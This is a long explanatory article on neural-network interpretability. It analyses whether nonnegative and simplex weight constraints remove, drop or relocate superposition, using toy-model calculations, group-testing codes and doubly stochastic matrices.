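# Do nonnegative and sum-to-one weight constraints remove superposition or move it elsewhere?

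## Superposition, the two constraints, and what would count as moving it

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by connection strengths called weights, adds up the products and passes a new list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. Training sets the weights, so no engineer chooses what each activation represents. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work this out afterwards. In many networks a single activation helps represent several unrelated things, which makes their work harder than if each activation represented one recognisable thing.

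The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles to each other. One proposed remedy is to require nonnegative weights, so that a layer can add parts together but never subtract them. A stricter version also requires the weights to sum to one. The aim is for each feature to have its own coordinate. But the network might instead lose some features, or features might still share dimensions in a part of the network that the restriction does not cover.

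A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer whose coordinates are special, for instance because each passes through an activation function. The activation function here is usually ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero.

### A neuron for cat faces and car fronts

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle trait, they generated images that make the neuron fire strongly. The images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared trait. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated features, is called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds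 to only one is monosemantic. If a neuron that responds to five features feeds into another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

Olah and colleagues put this down to a shortage of neurons. A space of m dimensions holds only m mutually orthogonal directions, but exponentially many that are almost orthogonal, so a layer can fit in extra features by letting their directions overlap. The price is interference, the false signal that one feature causes in the readout of another because their directions overlap. If the directions for cat faces and car fronts both lean on the same neuron, a photograph of a car also nudges the readout for cats. Later computation can filter out a small nudge, and serious confusion arises mainly when both are in the picture. That makes feature sparsity important, meaning how rarely a feature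 is active. (Weight sparsity is a different thing, the share of weights that are zero.)

Cammarata, who co-wrote the essay, has since rejected this account of InceptionV1, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field misread its canonical examples, including the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata blames architectural problems that overloaded the later layers and weak tools that made those layers look worse than they were. With ordinary architectural improvements and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, whereas the first studies had found almost none. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, the neuron is still a fair example of polysemanticity but a poor one of superposition, and clean neurons in a constrained network prove little until someone compares it with an unconstrained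 network of the same design.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

When features outnumber neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) attributes this to the pigeonhole principle. But polysemantic neurons do not by themselves imply superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, states explicitly.

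Rotation gives the simplest counterexample. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees, to (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, makes both neurons vary with both features. The directions are still orthogonal, so neither feature disturbs the other's readout, and rotating them back restores the original code. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this case to argue that superposition should be defined in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, draw the same contrast between rotated and overlapping directions.

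Accidents of training are another cause. Shi and colleagues describe simplified models with at least as many neurons as features, in which the random starting weights happen to place several features on one neuron and regularisation or noise then keeps them there. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports a network that learned overlapping codes for eight logical clauses, even though it had 16 first-layer neurons and could have given each clause its own. The paper's explanation is that there are many more overlapping solutions than non-overlapping ones, so training is more likely to reach an overlapping one and stay there.

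If a layer already has enough dimensions to represent each feature separately, a constraint that realigns rotated features with the neuron axes or separates features that overlap by accident will make its neurons monosemantic. This makes the layer easier to interpret, but it isn't evidence about superposition.

Researchers have not settled how much superposition large language models contain. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn a new set of directions for describing it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once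 in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. On the other side of the question, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep per word fragment to hold its predictions nearly steady. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. None of these studies compares the number of features with the number of dimensions, so none settles whether a layer is in superposition.

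### The toy model

Counting features requires knowing them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore built a network whose features they specified themselves. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each is zero with probability S and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1, so a higher S means sparser features. The network compresses x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuilds it:

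h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is an m × n matrix whose entry Wₖᵢ is the weight from feature i to hidden dimension k. Column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and its length ‖Wᵢ‖ is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not. Row k shows which features dimension k responds to. The network uses the transpose of W to rebuild the input. The bias b is a list of n constants, one per output. It lets the network fill in an average value for a feature it does not represent, and a negative bias cuts off small false signals. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by feature importance.

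For a single feature the output is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If feature i is absent and the interference is negative, ReLU wipes it out at no cost. Positive interference leaks through unless a negative bias cancels it.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension, with W = [1, −1]. The features are called an antipodal pair because they are stored in opposite directions. Here h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The network recovers either feature perfectly when the other is off, but if both are fully on, h is zero and it recovers neither. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected error for on/off features that are each on independently with probability p. It is 2p² if the features share the dimension and p if the network stores one and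 ignores the other, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 its expected error is fifty times smaller.

To express how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one, and this time the sum includes feature i itself. In the antipodal pair, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each feature has a dimensionality of one half. A feature orthogonal to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and a feature whose weights are all zero is assigned 0. Scherlis and colleagues, who call the same quantity capacity, prove that the dimensionalities in a layer add up to at most m.

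The measure depends only on angles and relative lengths, so the two features rotated by 45 degrees each score a perfect 1 even though both neurons are polysemantic. A feature whose column has shrunk almost to nothing also scores 1 if the column is orthogonal to the rest, so the score is safe to interpret only alongside ‖Wᵢ‖.

### The two constraints

The nonnegative weight constraint is Wₖᵢ ≥ 0 for every k and i. The simplex constraint also requires the weights in each column or each row to sum to one. If each column sums to one, Σₖ Wₖᵢ = 1, each feature has one unit of weight to divide among the dimensions. If each row sums to one, Σᵢ Wₖᵢ = 1, each dimension computes a weighted average of the features.

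Both constraints apply to weights, not activations. In h = ReLU(Wx), no hidden activation can be negative, but W can have entries of either sign, so one feature can suppress a neuron that another excites. Every neuron in InceptionV1 passes through a ReLU, so the cat-and-car neuron arose in a network whose neuron outputs were already nonnegative. Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF), an older method of data analysis, constrains factors instead. It approximates a nonnegative data matrix X by a product AB of two smaller nonnegative matrices. Applying NMF to a network's recorded activations produces nonnegative factors that describe the network, but it doesn't change the signs of the network's weights. A theorem about identifiability, the property that only the true factors (up to order and scale) solve the factorization problem, is therefore not yet a theorem about trained weights.

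One reason nonnegative weights might help is that they prevent features from cancelling each other. The toy model's inputs are never negative, so with W ≥ 0 each hidden value is a sum of terms that are zero or positive. If the sum is zero, every feature with a positive weight into that dimension is absent. In the antipodal code, by contrast, a hidden value of zero might mean that neither feature is present or that both are present in equal strength.

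The other reason concerns rotation. In the unconstrained toy model, one can multiply W by any rotation matrix O and get the same outputs, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. The hidden coordinates are therefore arbitrary, and it makes no sense to ask whether a feature has its own neuron. A sign constraint applies to each coordinate separately, so the choice of axes matters. For example, the 45-degree rotation above needs a weight of −1/√2, which the constraint rules out. Some freedom remains, because a W whose entries are all well above zero can rotate slightly before any entry becomes negative.

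Neither reason guarantees that features get separate neurons. For example, W = [1, 1] maps two features to one dimension, yet it satisfies both the nonnegativity constraint and the column version of the simplex constraint.

### Removed, dropped or relocated

Elhage and colleagues describe a network in training as either ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition, or giving it its own dimension. Adding a constraint can move features between these states. We call superposition *removed* if features that used to share neurons get their own, features *dropped* if the network no longer represents them, and sharing *relocated* if it still happens, but outside the constrained part of the network.

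The first outcome, removal without loss, is possible at the same width only if the layer already had enough dimensions for all its features. Dimensionalities add up to at most m, so no more than m features can score 1. If a layer carried 50 features in 20 dimensions, at least 30 must be dropped, keep overlapping or move elsewhere unless the layer is widened.

Sharing can continue in several places.

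*Other layers.* InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. Olah and colleagues found that the network spreads this car feature in the next layer over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Checking only the first of these layers would show a clean car neuron and miss the superposition in the next.

The toy model uses W both to compress features and to reconstruct them, so a constraint on W applies to both steps. Most networks have separate incoming and outgoing weights. In a variant of the toy model with separate weights, Elhage and colleagues observed neurons that take in two features with weights such as 2 and −½ and pass them on with weights ½ and 2, while a second neuron inhibits the output that would otherwise receive a false signal. A constraint on the incoming weights alone would still allow that inhibition.

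*Small activations that later weights rescale.* Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, so a small activation can matter as much as a large one. Inspecting only a neuron's strongest responses can therefore mislead. The same experiments produced many neurons with one large weight for a primary feature and small weights for others, and these neurons look monosemantic at high activations but polysemantic at lower ones.

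A negative output bias removes small positive interference, so overlapping features add less to the loss even when every weight is nonnegative. Hidden biases can also make a constraint on activations ineffective. When Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer and allowed it a bias, training made the biases positive, which shifted the neurons into the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged. Without a bias, a network with enough features produced a similar effect by averaging over many of them.

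Telling the outcomes apart requires looking beyond the neurons and testing whether each feature's value can be recovered. In a toy model, one can also read the column lengths, the overlaps between columns and the number of sizeable weights in each row directly from the weight matrix. Recovery is usually scored with R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a guess no better than the average. In the antipodal pair, the best linear decoder never achieves an R² above one half, while a ReLU decoder approaches 1 as the features become sparser, so a linear test alone could count a shared feature as a dropped one. The measurements have to cover the unconstrained parts of the network as well as the constrained ones, and the baseline has to be an unconstrained network of the same width.

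| Outcome | Features recoverable, against the baseline | Sharing in the constrained part | Sharing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | As many | Little or none | No increase |
| Dropped | Fewer | Little or none | No increase |
| Relocated | As many, or nearly | Little or none | Persists or grows |
| No effect | As many, or nearly | Persists | No increase |

We don't have a list of a real network's features, and substitutes for one can mislead. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that researchers can check monosemanticity directly only when they know the true concepts. Otherwise they rely on proxies, such as whether a verbal description of a unit predicts when it will fire. Zhang and Wang also stress that monosemanticity is a property of single units. A layer that has dropped half its features can still score perfectly, so counting monosemantic neurons cannot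 distinguish the first two rows of the table. The count can also be wrong. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied neurons that fire for both the lender and the riverside sense of "bank". Under standard metrics, these neurons count as combining two unrelated concepts, but much of the overlap comes from neurons that respond to the word form. In models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning.

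## What geometry allows when weights cannot be negative

Here the toy model's weight matrix W cannot have negative entries. The model uses W for both compression and readout, so the constraint applies to both. The biases can take either sign.

If no weight is negative, the overlap between features i and j, Wᵢ·Wⱼ = Σₖ WₖᵢWₖⱼ, cannot be negative either, so their directions can be at most 90 degrees apart. This excludes the arrangements that the unconstrained model tends to learn. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove that when the toy model's features use up its whole capacity, they form tight frames, which are evenly spread sets of directions such as antipodal pairs and triangles. The directions in a triangle are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an overlap of −½, and rotating the triangle does not change this.

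Only positive overlaps remain, and they produce positive interference, which ReLU does not remove by itself.

### Two features on one neuron

Suppose a model has two features and one hidden dimension, and each feature is active with probability p, with a value uniform between 0 and 1 when active. In the antipodal solution, W = [1, −1], errors arise only when both features are active. If x₁ is the larger, the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and 0, so each is off by x₂ and the total squared error is 2x₂². The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6, so the expected loss is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

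With nonnegative weights, one option is to drop a feature. W = [1, 0] rebuilds feature 1 perfectly, and the best constant guess for feature 2 is its mean, p/2. The loss is then the variance of feature 2, p/3 − p²/4.

The other obvious option is to merge the features with W = [1/√2, 1/√2]. Both outputs then equal (x₁ + x₂)/2, so each is off by half the difference between the features. The expected loss is again p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1, dropping and merging both give an expected loss of 0.0308, compared with 0.0033 for the antipodal solution.

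Representing both features with unequal weights does slightly better. W = [1, 0.45] with biases of −0.14 and 0.02 gives a loss of 0.0297 at p = 0.1, and varying the weights and biases around these values doesn't visibly reduce it further. A strong hidden signal then mostly indicates feature 1, and the negative bias keeps weak signals from feature 2 out of the output for feature 1.

No nonnegative setting gets close to the antipodal loss. Let W = [a, c] with a ≥ c ≥ 0, so that h = ax₁ + cx₂. Each output is the ReLU of a nonnegative multiple of h plus a constant, so it never falls as h rises. Suppose only one feature is active, with value t. The output for feature 2 should be 0 if the active feature is feature 1 and t if it is feature 2. But h is at least as large on the feature-1 input, so the output is too. If the output is y on the feature-2 input, the two squared errors add up to at least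 y² + (t − y)², which is at least t²/2. Averaging this bound over t gives 1/6, and each kind of input occurs with probability p(1 − p), so the expected squared error for feature 2 is at least p(1 − p)/6.

The loss under the constraint is therefore at least p(1 − p)/6 for any biases. At p = 0.1 this bound is 0.015, or 4.5 times the antipodal loss. The gap widens as features become sparser, because the antipodal loss shrinks with p² and the constrained loss only with p. At p = 0.01 the constrained loss is at least 49 times the antipodal loss.

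For dense features, the sign constraint does not increase the loss in this comparison. Setting the two formulas equal shows that merging beats the antipodal code once p exceeds 4/7. Tom McGrath found the same kind of solution in the unconstrained model, in a comment published alongside Elhage and colleagues' paper. McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases, and showed that when features are dense and both matter, the best weights are both close to 1/√2. The sign constraint therefore matters most for sparse features, which also favour superposition.

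### Orthogonal features cannot share a neuron

Suppose two nonnegative feature directions are exactly orthogonal. Their dot product is a sum of nonnegative terms that equals zero, so every term is zero. This means at least one of the two features has zero weight on each neuron, so the features share no neurons.

The best argument for the nonnegativity constraint is that it prevents orthogonal features from sharing a neuron. If all the represented features are orthogonal, a layer of m neurons can represent at most m of them, and if it represents exactly m, each has one neuron to itself. A feature dimensionality of 1 therefore becomes more informative. Without the constraint, rotated features can have a dimensionality of 1 even on polysemantic neurons, but with it, a represented feature with that dimensionality shares its neurons with no other.

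Any further feature has to overlap with others or drop out, and the constraint makes overlap more harmful. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) restates a classical lower bound on interference. If n feature directions in m dimensions have length one and the network reads them out with the same weights, the squared overlaps sum to at least n(n − m)/m over all ordered pairs of distinct features. Only tight frames reach this minimum.

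In a tight frame, the rows of W are orthogonal. Nonnegative rows can be orthogonal only if no feature has weight on two neurons. With more than m features, at least two must lie on the same neuron and point in the same direction, so the network cannot tell them apart. A nonnegative code that keeps more than m features distinct therefore always has more interference than the minimum.

### Six features on four neurons

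Extra interference does not make a code useless. Four neurons form six different pairs, so six features can each have a pair of their own:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network rebuilds each feature by adding the activations of its two neurons, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU. Suppose only A is active, at full strength. Neurons 1 and 2 are then at 1 and the others at 0. The output for A is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Features B, C, D and E each share one neuron with A, so their outputs are 1 − 1 = 0. F shares none, and ReLU turns its −1 into 0. By symmetry, the network exactly recovers any feature that is active alone at full strength.

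All the code's weights are nonnegative, yet every neuron carries three features. Each feature has a dimensionality of one half, the same as in an antipodal pair. The code holds fewer features than the eight that four neurons could store as antipodal pairs. When its columns are scaled to length one, their squared overlaps add up to twice the theoretical minimum.

The code loses weak signals, which is one of its two weaknesses. When a lone feature has strength x, its output is 2x − 1, so a feature at half strength gives an output of zero.

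The other appears when several features are active. If A and F are both on, all four neurons are at 1 and the network's readout marks all six features as active. B and E together, or C and D, produce the same four values, so no decoder can tell the three cases apart. When the active features share a neuron, the hidden values still identify them, but the readout is wrong. With A and B on, it gives each a value of 2 and also marks C and D as active.

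Whether the code is worth using depends on feature sparsity. If features are so rare that they almost never coincide, and their values are uniformly distributed, the expected squared error per active feature is 1/12, or about 0.083. Shrinking the weights to about 0.96 and the bias to −0.75 reduces the error to 0.056. Giving four features their own neurons and dropping the other two gives an average error of 0.111, so sharing neurons can halve the error. Antipodal pairs would reduce the error to zero.

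At p = 0.1, features are active together too often for sharing neurons to help. With weights of 1 and a bias of −1, inputs with one or two active features already contribute 0.069 to the loss, more than the 0.062 total from dropping two features. A constrained network may therefore drop features at one level of sparsity and share neurons at another, so experiments with trained toy models have to vary sparsity.

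### Negative biases do the filtering

In the six-feature code, the bias of −1 keeps the features apart. If the biases also had to be nonnegative, every input to a ReLU would be a sum of nonnegative terms, and ReLU would leave it unchanged. The network would then reduce to x′ = WᵀWx + b, which is linear.

Superposition never reduces the loss in a linear network, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of σ²(n − m) on the expected loss of a linear network with m dimensions when the n features are independent and each has variance σ². Dropping n − m features and guessing their averages achieves this bound, so merging features can match dropping them but never beat it. This explains why the two options have the same loss in the two-feature case. The small gain from the lopsided solution there came from its negative bias.

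The same is true of deeper networks. If the inputs, weights and biases are all nonnegative, every ReLU passes its input unchanged, and any number of layers amounts to a single linear map. Forbidding negative biases would remove the incentive for superposition, but it would also remove nearly all of what a network can compute.

Nonnegative weights can even support computation on shared neurons if the biases are negative. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the logical AND of every pair of on/off features. Each neuron has a weight of 1 on a random subset of the features and a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of them are on. To read the AND of a pair, the network averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both features. Other active features sometimes activate the same neurons, but these false signals mostly average out if few features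 are on at once.

The exact size of the bias also matters. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies how wide a layer must be for a network to read pairwise ANDs from features in superposition. Its feature directions are random Gaussian vectors, so about half of the weights are negative. A readout adds the signals of two features, which ideally gives 0, 1 or 2, and compares the sum with a threshold. When k of the m features are active and k grows much more slowly than m, a layer needs about 8k log m dimensions to get every answer right with high probability using the obvious threshold of 1.5, but about 2k log m using the best threshold.

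In this case the best threshold is close to 2. Pairs with at least one absent feature vastly outnumber pairs with both present, so false alarms are the main risk. A stronger negative bias reduces false alarms but also hides weak features. The same trade-off applies to nonnegative codes.

### How many features can be active at once

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives an exact test for the toy model's readout. Features are either on or off, and the network only has to report which ones are on, a task called support recovery. The test finds the largest k for which some choice of biases gives the right answer for every set of up to k active features.

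Recovery works if and only if, for every feature i, the sizes of its k largest positive overlaps and its k − 1 most negative overlaps with other features add up to less than ‖Wᵢ‖². Positive overlaps can make an absent feature look present, and negative overlaps can hide one that is present.

The test holds for any real matrix W, including one with nonnegative weights. With no negative overlaps, the condition is that the k largest overlaps add up to less than ‖Wᵢ‖², and a suitable bias is minus their sum. In the six-feature code, ‖Wᵢ‖² is 2 and the largest overlaps are 1. The code passes the test with one active feature, since 1 < 2, and the formula gives the bias of −1. It fails with two active features, since 1 + 1 is not less than 2.

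Larger codes do better if each feature uses more neurons and any two features share few of them. If each feature uses three neurons and no two features share more than one, each feature uses up three pairs of neurons. There are 4,851 pairs among 99 neurons, so at most 1,617 features fit. A Steiner triple system, a set of triples in which every pair occurs exactly once, reaches this limit. Such a system exists whenever the number of neurons leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 6, and 99 leaves 3.

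In this code, each neuron helps represent 49 features, and each feature has a dimensionality of 1/17. Two features can be active at once because two overlaps of 1 add up to less than ‖Wᵢ‖² = 3. A bias of −2 then keeps active features above zero and inactive ones at or below it.

Kautz and Singleton introduced codes of this kind in 1964, decades before neural-network interpretability, and called them superimposed codes. Group testing uses them when a laboratory mixes many samples into shared tests to find the few positive ones. A test comes out positive if any sample in it is positive. Samples correspond to features and tests to neurons. Since one sample cannot cancel another, the design is necessarily nonnegative. *Lectures on Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) defines the codes by the property that if up to s samples are positive, the tests they trigger never include all the tests of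 any other sample.

If every feature uses w neurons and any two share at most λ, this property holds for up to (w − 1)/λ active features, rounded down. *Group testing schemes from codes and designs* (2015) credits this rule to Kautz and Singleton. The rule gives a limit of one active feature for the six-feature code and two for the triples, which agrees with the exact test.

Kautz and Singleton also found a way to build large codes from polynomials. For example, 121 neurons can be divided into 11 groups of 11, with the groups and the neurons within each group numbered 0 to 10. Each feature is assigned a different polynomial of degree at most two, with arithmetic modulo 11, which allows 11³ = 1,331 features. A feature uses one neuron in each group, the one whose number equals the polynomial's value at the group's number. Two different polynomials of degree at most two agree at no more than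 two points, so two features share at most two neurons.

| Code | Neurons | Features | Neurons per feature | Features per neuron | Largest overlap | Features on at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Triples | 99 | 1,617 | 3 | 49 | 1 | 2 |
| Polynomials | 121 | 1,331 | 11 | 121 | 2 | 5 |

These counts assume that active features are at full strength. To handle five active features, the polynomial code needs a bias of −10, and a lone feature then registers only above 10/11 of full strength. A bias of −2 would lower that threshold to 2/11, but would guarantee correct answers only when one feature is active at a time.

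### Do signed weights hold many more?

The two main worst-case theorems in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* assume both positive and negative weights. One is that random Gaussian matrices, with high probability, handle a number of active features of order at least √(m/log n). The other concerns equiangular tight frames, in which all overlaps have the same, smallest possible size. A nonnegative code with more features than neurons cannot be such a frame, because its features would have to coincide.

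Signed codes have only a modest advantage, however. For an equiangular frame with 121 neurons and 1,331 features, the theorem's formula gives six active features, while the nonnegative polynomial code allows five. No real frame of exactly that size exists, so six is only a benchmark. The advantage is modest because the signed frame's overlaps, though smaller, can both cause false alarms and hide active features, while nonnegative overlaps can only cause false alarms.

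The growth rates are also similar. *Sparse Combinatorial Group Testing* (2017) reports that, in the worst case, the polynomial codes need on the order of k² log²n / log²k neurons for n features with k active. *On the Optimality of the Kautz-Singleton Construction in Probabilistic Group Testing* (2018) reports that a later construction by Porat and Rothschild reduces this to k² log n. The guarantee for Gaussian matrices has the same form.

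Far fewer neurons suffice if the active features are random and the code only has to work with high probability. The same 2018 paper shows that suitably chosen polynomial codes then need only on the order of k log n tests. This result relies on the group-testing decoder, which checks only whether each test is positive.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* also has a theorem for random active features, which gives a comparable rate for tight frames with small overlaps. The theorem formally covers any real W, but its guarantee weakens as the largest singular value of W (the most W can stretch an input) grows. Nonnegative columns all point partly in a common direction, which makes this value large, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the code of triples.

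A layer with nonnegative weights can still represent on/off features in superposition, and can do so with little loss of capacity. The constraint affects graded features more, because the bias that removes interference also removes weak signals.

### Negative outgoing weights restore the antipodal code

So far the constraint has applied to both compression and readout. A designer might instead constrain only the incoming weights. In the six-feature code, suppose the readout for feature A is

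x′_A = ReLU(½(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄))

and the other features follow the same pattern, with +½ for their own neurons and −½ for the rest. If A alone is active with strength x, the readout for A returns exactly x. B, C, D and E each receive one positive and one negative contribution, which cancel, and F receives −x, which ReLU removes. The network now recovers a lone feature at any strength, without a bias.

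Subtracting ½ from every entry of W shows why. The column for A becomes ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and the column for F becomes ½(−1, −1, 1, 1). These are opposites, as are the columns for B and E and for C and D. The nonnegative code is therefore three antipodal pairs plus a constant, which the outgoing weights cancel. It also has the usual weakness of antipodal pairs. If A and F are equally active, the network now outputs no features, whereas before it output all of them.

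Any signed code with m − 1 dimensions can be made nonnegative by using m dimensions. The code can be rotated into the part of m-dimensional space where each column's entries add up to zero. Adding the same large enough constant to every entry then makes them all nonnegative. If the original zero-sum columns are used as outgoing weights, the constant cancels and the outputs match those of the signed code. A ReLU on the hidden layer changes nothing, because the hidden values are never negative.

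A sign constraint on incoming weights alone therefore requires at most one extra neuron. It does not remove superposition, because features still share neurons and the outgoing weights can do the subtraction that the incoming weights cannot. It may make the neurons harder to interpret, because adding a constant to the incoming weights gives almost every feature a positive weight into almost every neuron.

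The same trick works in compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from a small number of measurements. Researchers there use both signed random matrices and sparse binary ones, which resemble the codes above. Shi and colleagues explain that, with a suitable signed matrix, a decoder that searches for the sparsest signal that fits the measurements can recover any k active values among n from on the order of k log(n/k) measurements. Adding a constant to every entry makes the matrix nonnegative, and with one extra measurement the decoder can subtract the constant's contribution. Unlike the toy model's readout, this decoder also recovers graded values exactly, including weak ones.

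## What a sum-to-one constraint adds

A layer with nonnegative weights can still store more features than it has neurons, if each feature uses several neurons and a negative bias filters out the overlap. The simplex constraint also requires weights to sum to one, and its effect depends on whether this applies to each feature's weights (a column of W), each neuron's weights (a row) or both. Most published methods apply the simplex constraint to a factor in a matrix factorization, rather than to the rows or columns of W.

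### When each feature's weights sum to one

Suppose every column of W sums to one and each feature spreads its weight evenly over k neurons, so that each weight is 1/k. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the signal is ‖Wᵢ‖² = k × (1/k)² = 1/k, so a feature on four neurons comes out at a quarter of its strength. If two features share s neurons, their overlap is s/k², which is s/k of the signal. If each weight were 1 instead, the signal would be k and the overlap s, so the constraint shrinks both by a factor of k² and leaves the ratio of interference to signal unchanged.

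A later gain, which multiplies the readout by a constant, therefore cancels the constraint. For example, the earlier code stores each of six features on a pair of its four neurons. Halving its weights makes each column sum to one and divides every signal and overlap by four, so a gain of four restores them. Most networks have such a gain, for instance in separate outgoing weights or the learned scale of a normalisation layer.

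Without a gain, the sum-to-one constraint favours concentrated weights. The signal ‖Wᵢ‖² is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if the column is one-hot (a single 1 and zeros elsewhere). If the layer has at least as many neurons as features, the network can reconstruct every input perfectly only by giving each feature exactly one neuron of its own. Nonnegativity alone is less strict because it lets a feature spread over spare neurons.

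If the layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own, the sum-to-one constraint forces superposition instead of removing it. Dropping a feature means setting its column to zero, and a column of zeros does not sum to one. With two features and one neuron, the only permitted matrix is W = [1, 1], so both features must share the neuron. At p = 0.1, the best biases (about −0.35) give a loss of 0.035, compared with 0.031 for dropping one feature, which the constraint forbids.

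The same thing happens with six features on four neurons. The table gives the expected squared error per active feature when features are almost never active together, using the best bias for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Columns sum to one? | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Four features alone, two dropped | No | 0.111 |
| One neuron per feature, two neurons carrying two features each | Yes | 0.123 |
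| Pair code without gain | Yes | 0.153 |
| Pair code with gain | Yes | 0.056 |

Without a gain, putting each feature on a single neuron gives a lower error than the pair code, but two of the four neurons are still polysemantic. Moving a few percent of a shared feature's weight to a less crowded neuron lowers the error slightly further, so the weights need not end up exactly one-hot. A network with separate outgoing weights can also drop all the unwanted features by putting them on one neuron and setting its outgoing weights to zero, which leaves one fewer neuron for the other features.

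### When each neuron's weights sum to one

When every row of W sums to one, a neuron is monosemantic only if its row is one-hot, but a row that averages all the features satisfies the constraint too. The constraint also allows a column of zeros, so several neurons can copy the same feature while other features go unrepresented.

If the outgoing weights are free, requiring each neuron's incoming weights to sum to one adds no restriction beyond nonnegativity, except that the weights can't all be zero. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by the sum of those weights, and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same sum, leaves the network's output unchanged. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron, 2022) uses the same scaling freedom to make the columns of one NMF factor sum to one without loss of generality.

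### When both sum to one

The weights in the matrix add up to n if all n columns sum to one, and to m if all m rows do, so both constraints can hold only when n = m. A nonnegative matrix that satisfies both is called doubly stochastic. A layer with as many neurons as features cannot be in superposition, so the double constraint rules superposition out. Superposition is possible again if the columns must still sum to one but the rows only need equal sums. The halved pair code meets this looser constraint, with columns that sum to 1 and rows that sum to 1.5.

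In the square case, by Birkhoff's theorem, every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which have a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The doubly stochastic matrices form a solid with flat faces. Its corners are the permutation matrices, in which each feature has its own neuron.

Away from the corners, neurons mix features. If one neuron computes 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ and another computes 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂, both are polysemantic, but a linear readout with weights of 1.75 and −0.75 recovers each feature exactly. If all four weights are 0.5, the neurons are identical and no readout can separate the features. A nonnegative linear readout can recover the features exactly only at a corner, so constraining both the neuron weights and the readout weights forces monosemantic neurons here, provided the network has to keep every feature.

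Some large networks already use doubly stochastic matrices, but they use them to keep training stable, since such matrices cannot amplify a signal. *cmHC* (2026) describes a design by the AI company DeepSeek that splits the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, into several parallel streams. A doubly stochastic matrix then mixes them. This matrix mixes whole streams, so even a permutation would only reorder them and leave the features within each stream as entangled as before.

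DeepSeek's method also never reaches a permutation exactly. It uses exponentiation to make a matrix of positive numbers, then rescales the rows and columns in turn until every row and column sums to one. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) explains that this produces only matrices whose entries are all positive.

### What pushes weights to the corners

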